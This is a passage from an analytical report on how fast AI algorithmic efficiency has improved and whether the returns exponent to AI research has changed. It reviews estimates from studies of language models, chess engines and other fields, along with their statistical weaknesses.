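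These confounders do not rule out a rise in r. The steady pace of the index since 2024 counts against a single burst of research productivity, because the extra growth from a burst would have a half-life of 10 to 20 months and much of it should have faded by now. Higher returns would fit that steady pace, but so would a series of new gains from thinking time, reinforcement learning and data. We know that all three grew, so they are the safer explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a measure of total research input across 2024, which no developer has published.

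### Published rates of algorithmic progress

Direct estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises might be a better way to look for a bend than an index of capabilities. The earliest well-known estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to a larger set of image classifiers. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year.

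For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. It uses a statistical model to explain each language model's performance by its size, training data and release date. The later study by Ho and colleagues estimates k from three Llama families, then tracks how the software term, b, rises among the best models. Whitfill and colleagues combine their theory with data on how time horizons rise with compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

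MIRI uses a more direct method. It takes a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for each score identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the required compute fell between 2023 and 2025.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Interval |
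|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 6 (80%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading language models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across Llama families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
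| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- or 57-fold, with an overall view of 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) for the overall view |

The estimates in the table differ in what they measure, and the intervals for language models overlap widely, so the increase from less than twofold to nearly 60-fold a year does not establish that progress has sped up.

The largest difference is between catching up to the frontier and moving it. A company that wants to match an existing model already knows the goal is achievable, and it can save compute through distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3% of its training compute. MIRI counts such savings, while Ho and colleagues exclude models they know were distilled. But this choice can't explain the whole gap, because including distilled models lowers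 Ho and colleagues' estimate only from sixfold to about fivefold.

The estimates also depend on the period and the stages of training they cover. The threefold estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it excludes reasoning models. MIRI's data include those models and their longer thinking time. The other recent studies capture some of the gains from later training stages, but public data on those stages are too sparse for a reliable estimate. Anthropic puts these gains at threefold a year, but it describes the figure as informal and does not explain it.

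Results also vary widely within a single study. The estimate by Ho and colleagues depends on k, because the less compute helps, the more of the improvement must come from better software. Values of k from Llama 2 give fourfold a year and values from Llama 3.1 give 20-fold, and nobody knows why the two families differ so much. Estimating k from all models together gives only about threefold, but this method probably counts some software gains as compute gains. A simple regression of capability on compute and time gives 20-fold.

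MIRI's two figures come from the same set of fitted lines, which track the training compute needed to reach a given score. The median line falls 16-fold a year, while an average that gives more weight to the scores MIRI considers most informative falls 57-fold. Individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold. The highest values arise when the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently and a more efficient one followed soon after. GPT-5, for example, performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute and came out about a month later. A line through those two models would imply a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

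A critic commenting on MIRI's post argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which were both trained with unusually large amounts of compute. When MIRI repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The median is the safer figure because a few outlying lines hardly affect it. MIRI also regards the slower fall in the cost of running models as weak evidence for a lower rate.

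The statistical models have a different weakness. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that they assume all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the best software also use the most compute, the models attribute some of the gains from software to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If developers with less compute have the best software, the models overestimate it. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the 2024 study's estimate. The scale-dependent innovations described earlier also make the measured rate depend on how fast developers scale up.

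Several sources nevertheless give similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the required compute or cost halves every six to eight months, about a three- to fourfold reduction each year. But one is the 2024 pre-training estimate, one is Amodei's guess, and one comes from the prices of using open models. Most of the recent studies also rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so they could share errors.

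None of these estimates can show whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. That would require applying the same method to the same kind of model before and after 2024. MIRI comes closest because it repeated its analysis using only models released since July 2024. The median was 17-fold a year and the weighted average 71-fold, compared with 16- and 57-fold for the full period. The small difference does not suggest a large acceleration, but most of the lines in the full analysis already started in 2024 or later, so there is very little earlier data for comparison.

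## How much of the efficiency gain came from a few breakthroughs, and how much from scaling them up?

The rates in the last section show how fast the required compute fell, but not which inventions made it fall. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain one of these rates using the gains from individual inventions. They chose the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the required compute halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the resulting efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

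If a steady flow of new ideas produced the efficiency gain, the gain is a fair measure of what research achieved in those years. But developers may have got most of it by training ever larger models with one or two old ideas. In that case, later research achieved less than the total gain suggests, and estimates of the returns exponent, r, that rely on the total are too high.

### Removing one idea at a time

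Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components saved little. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its inputs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, by a factor of 1.67. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the network's internal signals before each processing step instead of after it.

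Multiplying the separate estimates of these gains overstates their combined effect. For the changes to the Transformer since 2017, the product of the separate gains was 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer raises the product to 21.7-fold, but a direct comparison of a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM showed a saving of only 7.9-fold.

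Gundlach and colleagues think this happens because the parts of an AI model are suited to one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing the two engines in a modern car would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage. Estimating the software level, A, by multiplying published gains will therefore probably give too high a figure.

Some innovations were too hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text, improve efficiency about twofold. Better data improves it up to threefold, and better tokenizers, which split text into units, about 1.6-fold. These gains bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

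### Why an old breakthrough keeps paying

The Transformer could account for much of the missing gain, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its error below a certain floor. Suppose that the old method, with compute C, has an error above this floor of p · C^(−a), and that the new method, with compute D, has an error of q · D^(−b). The exponents a and b are scaling exponents, and p and q are constants. The two methods perform equally well when:

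D = (q/p)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore:

C/D = constant · C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two scaling exponents, a and b, are equal, and it rises with compute, C, if b is larger than a. With a/b = 0.75, the gain rises as C^0.25, so 10,000 times more compute makes it ten times larger without any new algorithmic ideas.

In this formula, C is the compute that the old method would need. Developers scale up the new method, whose compute is D, and the gain rises even faster with D than with C, in proportion to D^(b/a − 1). With a/b = 0.75, that is D^(1/3), so training the new method with 10,000 times more compute makes the gain about 21 times larger.

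These exponents are close to the measured ones. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, a ratio of 0.72. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the exponent. Changing the optimizer also made little difference.

Their other scale-dependent breakthrough corrected a mistake about how to use additional compute. A developer with more compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or do some of both. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured bigger models. Under their formulas, a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. In 2022, the Chinchilla team found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 10 times each for the same increase in compute.

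The correction barely matters for small models but matters more as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives an efficiency gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and sevenfold at 10^23. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

### The reconstruction

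Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain is 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of the total number of doublings.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
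| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

On these figures, two breakthroughs produced 88% of the gain. The first version of the paper gave a total gain of 6,930-fold and put their share at about 90%. The revised total is still below the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the scaling exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

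The main weakness of the reconstruction is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest models in the scaling runs had 20 to 30 million parameters and took about 10^17 FLOP to train, by a rough calculation from their size. The reconstruction applies the curves to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two scaling exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured errors at 10^16 FLOP. The two breakthroughs still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

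Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that scaling up a few innovations probably explains a large share of measured progress. But he objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, because the slopes might change at larger scales. Better tuning might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

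The evidence for a very large gain in 2017 is fairly good, and more secure than the 352-fold figure for 2023, which depends on the extrapolation. The 77-fold gap given earlier is close to the 60-fold gain in Ho's study. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the results in the original Transformer paper. For example, an earlier translation system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10^18.

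The 22,000-fold target is uncertain too. Parker Whitfill pointed out that software quality differs between developers, and correcting for this might reduce the target by a factor of ten. That would make it smaller than the reconstruction meant to explain it.

### Growth without new ideas

Suppose the new method's advantage follows the a/b = 0.75 example, and developers increase training compute 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The compute-equivalent gain over the old method then rises 1.6-fold a year (4.1^(1/3)) for as long as compute keeps growing, even if all research in the field stops.

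An analyst who credits this growth to current research will overestimate r. For example, if measured software growth is 2.83-fold a year (a halving time of eight months) and research input doubles annually, as in the earlier worked example, r appears to be 1.5, because 2^1.5 is 2.83. This assumes that the field is growing at its long-run rate. But if scaling up the old breakthrough contributes 1.6-fold a year, new research contributes the remaining 1.77-fold, and r is about 0.8. The real size of the correction is unknown, but in this example it moves r from above 1 to below it.

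A breakthrough of this type can also look like a change in the returns exponent. While everyone trains LSTMs, scaling adds nothing to efficiency measured against an LSTM. After the switch to Transformers, measured software growth rises and stays higher, even if research input grows no faster. In the last section, that combination was the sign of a higher r. In this case, however, β and λ are unchanged, and the extra growth would stop if training compute stopped growing.

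One way to avoid the mistake is to compare algorithms at a fixed amount of training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does this with figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute rose over the period, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute since then has been much slower than the 13-month doubling time implies.

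Ho writes that he knows of no model of the returns to AI research that treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress. In their study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues make a related assumption by treating all software progress as a rise in the level of capability at every scale. They acknowledge that the slope of capability against scale might have changed instead, and leave the question to future work.

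A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that the statistical estimates would so easily show progress where there was none. The estimates use many models from different years, trained with different amounts of compute, so they should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. This method would work with enough varied data, but the commenter concedes that compute and release date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

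### The choice of baseline

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older model is used as the baseline, a problem Gundlach and colleagues call reference dependence. For example, in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models are always about twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

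The Jones law measures A relative to a starting date, so the choice of date can affect r. An analyst who uses the best software of 2012 as the baseline counts the Transformer's growing advantage every year. One who uses the best software of 2018 does not, and would get a lower r from the same research budgets. The later baseline is better for judging whether research since 2018 has become harder, because it leaves out gains that needed no further research. It is less useful for explaining how AI got from 2012 to today, because it omits the Transformer's real advantage at large scale.

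A high growth rate relative to an old baseline is also weak evidence of future algorithmic progress. Efficiency relative to the LSTM could keep rising for decades even if developers only trained the same kind of Transformer at larger scales, without improving their software.

### Better data

Better training data may have contributed more than either new architectures or scaling. Beren Millidge (2025) argues this from his experience in the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to a larger training set and, above all, to material aimed at the tasks that developers test. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics,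 code and multiple-choice questions.

Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence, but he proposes testing old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) later ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

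These gains also overlap. Together, the 2025 recipe and data improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

This result is consistent with the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues because the experiment leaves out both of the large breakthroughs they identify. It starts in 2019, after the Transformer was introduced, and it gives every recipe the best split between model size and text, which removes the Chinchilla correction. The two studies also measure performance differently. The 22,000-fold estimate uses prediction errors on two fixed collections of text, where better training data probably helps less than it does on test questions. Data may therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks since 2019 without explaining much of the 22,000-fold gain.

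Gains from better data may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models have limited capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can learn from almost any useful text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a big budget has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became counterproductive when compute was high enough. If that is typical, the 12-fold figure overstates how much the same methods help the largest models.

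Gains from data, unlike the Transformer's growing advantage, require continued work and spending. Shifting credit from scaling to data would therefore make the returns exponent r less overstated, provided that research input includes the whole data budget. But the supply of easy data improvements may be limited. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection from a fixed archive can't improve the data indefinitely. Synthetic data might remove this limit, but Patel and Han did not test it.

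Recent progress also suggests that scale doesn't explain everything. Ho, writing in early 2026, points out that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A scale-dependent innovation can't become more valuable unless it is scaled up, so better data is a more likely cause. Reasoning models are another, since their roughly tenfold gain took little extra training compute. However, Forethought suspects that reasoning training also depends on scale, because small models rarely solve hard problems and so produce few successes to reward, though no one has measured this effect cleanly.

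### The nanochat check

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts improvements by type. He credits the Transformer and its proper tuning, including the Chinchilla correction, with large gains. He estimates that other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He treats methods that let models handle long texts separately because he does not know how to express their value as an efficiency gain.

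Byrnes also separates optimizations for particular hardware, such as calculating with fewer bits or keeping chips busier. These take a lot of work but, like DeepSeek's savings, have firm limits. He suspects that Amodei's estimate of a fourfold yearly gain counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts their utilization from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get utilization back to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but it has only obtained the normal benefit of its new chips. Such work adds to research input without raising the software level, and so lowers r.

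Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost of training at about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and $73 for nanochat, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this fall could be the product of a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimizations and eightfold from better data.

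GPT-2 and nanochat are both Transformers with similar abilities, so the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs cannot inflate this comparison. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the training cost fell about 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. At 2.83-fold a year, it would have fallen about 1,450-fold. One pair of models proves little, but we would expect the slower rate if much of the measured progress at larger scales came from scaling up the Transformer.

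The split between the four causes is a guess, and Byrnes says he did not check it in detail. But Patel and Han's later experiment gave similar proportions, with a larger gain from data than from model recipes.

Another commenter objected that Byrnes relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested only a handful of innovations. Recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others, including the Muon optimizer and more finely divided mixtures of experts. Gundlach replied that the study ends in mid-2023 to match the estimate it was meant to explain. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the 88% figure, but it is a good reason not to apply that figure to progress since 2023.

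### A third breakthrough

We can't reliably predict the size of the next breakthrough from only two examples. Mixture-of-experts designs may already be a third breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage keeps growing with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are too far apart to give a reliable exponent for that growth, but if either is roughly right, even more of past progress depended on scale.

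A newer method's advantage also grows with compute, but much more slowly so far. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) start training with a shallow network and add layers partway through. Their best design needs 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project a 2.7-fold gain at 10^25. On that projection, each tenfold rise in compute increases the gain by about 11%. By comparison, the LSTM and Transformer exponents imply that a tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

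Chen and colleagues also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute. Its advantage over a standard Transformer at the same budget is only 1.8-fold, so most of the roughly twentyfold saving must come from other improvements since 2020.

Forethought argues that researchers could still make larger discoveries. With more compute, they might find new groups of useful algorithms that they could not have recognised at smaller scales. Past progress at low compute would then be a poor guide to future returns, which could be higher or lower than past ones.

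Such discoveries may also take a lot of compute to make. Sanderson and colleagues call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They tested several innovations on small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes. Three that they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and matched the standard design only as the models grew. This trend fits their theory, but the experiments did not reach a scale at which these methods clearly helped. Their estimates of large gains come from other published results.

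A team that relied on small experiments could easily have rejected such methods. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments come close to the size of the largest models. Henry Josephson, a member of the group, reports this objection in Epoch AI's newsletter and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than a few years ago. If useful experiments have to keep growing, each discovery takes more research input, which pushes the difficulty exponent β up. But a scale-dependent discovery is also worth more when developers train larger models, which pushes β down.

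## How high are the measured returns, and could the data show a change?

Researchers estimate the returns exponent, r, by dividing the rate at which software improves by the growth rate of research input. This works for a field growing at its long-run rate, because software then improves r times as fast as input grows. Erdil and colleagues apply the same method to the American economy, using productivity in place of software. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

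They call this the naive method, because it gives the wrong answer for a field that is temporarily growing faster or slower than its long-run rate. With enough data, they instead fit the Jones law with added random variation, choosing the constants that make the observed history most likely. The law has three constants (θ, β and λ), so fitting it takes at least four measurements of the software level, and more if the random variation is complicated.

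We often can't separate λ from β, even with a long record. American productivity and research input have risen together so steadily that their correlation is 0.97. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data therefore contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. They could not rule out that research input has no effect on productivity. If we assume it has some effect, we can get a usable estimate of r from the data, but we can't tell whether a breakthrough changed λ or β.

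### Computer chess

The best record of software progress that Erdil and colleagues found comes from Stockfish, the open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much new versions gain in Elo points, the standard measure of chess strength. They also know that doubling the engine's computing time adds about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues could therefore convert gains in strength into gains in efficiency, which gave them 255 measurements of the software level. They measured research input by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes to the engine.

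The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is about one standard error below 1, so the data are also consistent with an r of 1 or slightly more.

The naive method, which divides the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23%), gives an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. One possible reason is that most of the Stockfish record may come from a period of unusually fast progress. The fitted exponents imply a long-run growth rate of only 19% a year, and when λ and input growth are this low, any growth above the long-run rate takes roughly eight years to fall by half. The jump in 2020, when the developers adopted neural networks, also raises the average.

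That jump makes Stockfish an obvious place to look for a change in r, but Erdil and colleagues did not estimate r separately for the years before and after it. They modeled the jump as an unusually large random gain and held β and λ constant throughout, so they could not have detected a change in either.

The data from before the 2020 jump revealed little about breakthroughs. In one check, they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, choosing 80% so that the first part included the jump. When they left the jump out of the first part, the fitted model had almost no tendency to produce large jumps. An analyst relying on this model in 2019 would have considered the 2020 jump extremely unlikely.

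A before-and-after comparison would probably detect only a very large change. By a rough calculation, splitting the data would raise the standard error of each estimate to at least 0.2, so the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.3. The two estimates would have to differ by about 0.6 to stand out clearly from chance. The comparison would usually miss the change in the earlier worked example, where a breakthrough raises r from 0.8 to 1.2 by lowering β.

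The test counts are also an imperfect measure of research. Testing does seem to affect progress, since a model that includes this effect fits significantly better than one that doesn't (p = 0.004). But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas cause both the testing and the progress. To separate cause from effect, Erdil and colleagues needed something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, and they couldn't find a suitable example. Fishtest also didn't record the work outside chess programming that led to the neural-network methods.

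### One growth rate per field

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured research input by the number of people who published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
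| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources, such as the cheapest delivery plan. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs to reach a given level of skill, and the computer vision figure measures training compute.

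A single growth rate can't determine all the constants in the Jones law. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a broad probability distribution over the constants and updated it with the one figure they had for each field. Before the update, the 90% interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37, so even one figure helped a lot. But they caution that the results depend on the starting distribution, and that one figure isn't enough to test whether the law fits the field.

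All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it, and that result is weaker than it looks. SAT solvers improved more slowly than computer vision, and their r is higher only because the number of researchers grew slowly, by about 9% a year according to the naive estimate. Erdil and colleagues also inferred the two-year doubling time rather than measuring it directly. They relied on another study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

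The separate exponents are even less certain. The median λ for SAT solvers is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times as fast. This is hard to believe, and the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.4 to 11.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because it has the best data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives more weight to computer vision because it is closer to current AI research. Neither figure is a safe basis for deciding whether r is above or below 1 for language models, because the Stockfish figure, though fairly good, measures a narrow field, and the computer vision figure is rough.

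### Language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same method to language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, with the highest for language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting papers in each area, which leaves out much of the work inside companies.

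A second estimate uses OpenAI's compute spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute gets two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly two-thirds of research costs, so combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. With software growth estimated at about threefold a year, this implies an r of about 0.96.

Switching from papers to company resources therefore roughly halves the estimate for language models. Counting papers misses unpublished company research, while counting OpenAI's resources misses the work of academics and rival companies whose ideas OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. If so, the combined research input grew more slowly than OpenAI's did, and using it would make r somewhat higher than 0.96.

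### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought adds an estimate for algorithms in general to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and the estimates for other fields. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, although Forethought warns that this figure is especially unreliable. For problems with a million items, the median improvement was only 15% a year, which would give an r of about 2. The number of programmers is also a poor measure of how many people were trying to improve these algorithms.

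Forethought then adjusts its estimate of r upward for two reasons. First, developers also improve models after pre-training, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools, and find ways to make them run faster. Both kinds of gain multiply those from better training algorithms, and Forethought thinks this could raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly raise r by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess is that r is currently about 1 to 4.

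These adjustments are judgements, and they are valid only if research input also includes the people and compute that produced the extra gains. An analyst who adds gains from fine-tuning but counts only pre-training researchers will overestimate r. The range of 1 to 4 is also not adjusted down for gains from scaling up old ideas. In the earlier example, removing those gains lowered r from 1.5 to about 0.8, which would cancel almost all of one doubling.

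Forethought's last adjustment lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and some algorithms could be discovered only once researchers could test them at a larger scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the same increase in researchers would probably produce less progress. The lower range therefore applies to research on a fixed stock of chips and is not a corrected estimate of past returns.

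### How far the estimates can move

Varying the two growth rates shows how fragile these numbers are. The values of r in this table are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

| Yearly growth in software | r if research input grows 1.5-fold a year | r if it grows 2-fold | r if it grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

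Suppose research input doubles every year. If software improves threefold a year, r is 1.6, and if it improves tenfold a year, r is 3.3. Both rates of improvement are well within the range of published estimates for language models. The difference in r, 1.7, is about four times the 0.4 added by lowering β from 0.75 to 0.5, and about five times the 0.33 that a tenfold windfall every ten years would add.

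A constant error would do less harm to a comparison over time. If a method always measured software's logarithmic growth rate at twice its true value, r would also be twice its true value both before and after a breakthrough, and an analyst could still see whether it had risen by 50%. But breakthroughs often change the error. The Transformer did so because its advantage grows with scale, and reasoning models did so because they spend longer thinking.

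### Why a change would be hard to see

A single growth rate for a whole decade can't show a change within that decade. The computer vision estimate covers 2012 to 2022 and averages over every breakthrough in those years. Ho and Whitfill likewise assume that software for language models improved at a constant rate, though they acknowledge that reasoning models may have raised that rate. To test for a change, they would need several measurements from before each breakthrough and several from after it.

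Research input may also appear to change when only the labels have changed. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and were developed in large part through work on computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves that work out. Counting all vision researchers as well would include it, but would also add many people whose work has nothing to do with language models.

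Breakthroughs make this worse because they attract people from neighbouring fields. Suppose 10,000 people do research useful to a field, and their number grows by 10% a year, but only 1,000 of them describe their work as deep learning. After a breakthrough, that smaller number doubles within a year, mostly because people already doing related work adopt the label. If software improves by 50% that year, the naive method gives an r of 4.3 with the broad count and 0.6 with the narrow one.

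Money also tends to go where research already looks promising. If a new method makes progress easier and investors respond by hiring more researchers, the data will show more research and faster progress at the same time. Statistical estimates may then attribute progress from the new method to the extra researchers, which makes the estimates of λ, and therefore r, too high.

Even with perfect data, an analyst could for years mistake a one-time rise in research productivity, θ, for a rise in r. The next table compares the two using the earlier worked example. In one case, a breakthrough doubles θ, and in the other, it raises r by lowering β from 0.75 to 0.5. In both cases, the analyst applies the naive method to all the data since the breakthrough.

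| Years of data since the breakthrough | Measured r if θ doubles (true r is 0.8) | Measured r if β falls (true r is 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

For the first five years, the estimate of r is higher after the breakthrough that leaves r unchanged than after the one that raises it. At five years the two estimates are almost the same. At ten years they differ by 0.16, about one standard error of the Stockfish estimate, so even with the best available type of data we could barely distinguish them.

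An analyst with yearly data could do better by looking at how growth changes. Growth slows over time if only θ has risen and speeds up if β has fallen. But this test works only if research input keeps growing steadily and no second breakthrough arrives. Only seven years separate the Transformer from the first prominent reasoning model, so AI research has not had a decade without a breakthrough in which to make the comparison.

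The existing estimates therefore can't show that a breakthrough has changed r, and they can't show that none has.

### What experiments could reveal

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what existing data can show about returns to AI research, and that experiments would now be more useful. Their proposals would fix specific weaknesses in the estimates.

Patel and Han ran a small test of old and new recipes and data to measure how much software progress comes from better data. A larger test would show which work produced the gains, and therefore what to count as research input. If most of the gains came from data that companies bought, a count of researchers or papers would miss much of the input.

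Another proposal is to give researchers compute budgets at random and compare how much progress they make. In ordinary data, the most promising projects may get the most compute, but with random budgets, a difference in results would show what the extra compute achieved.
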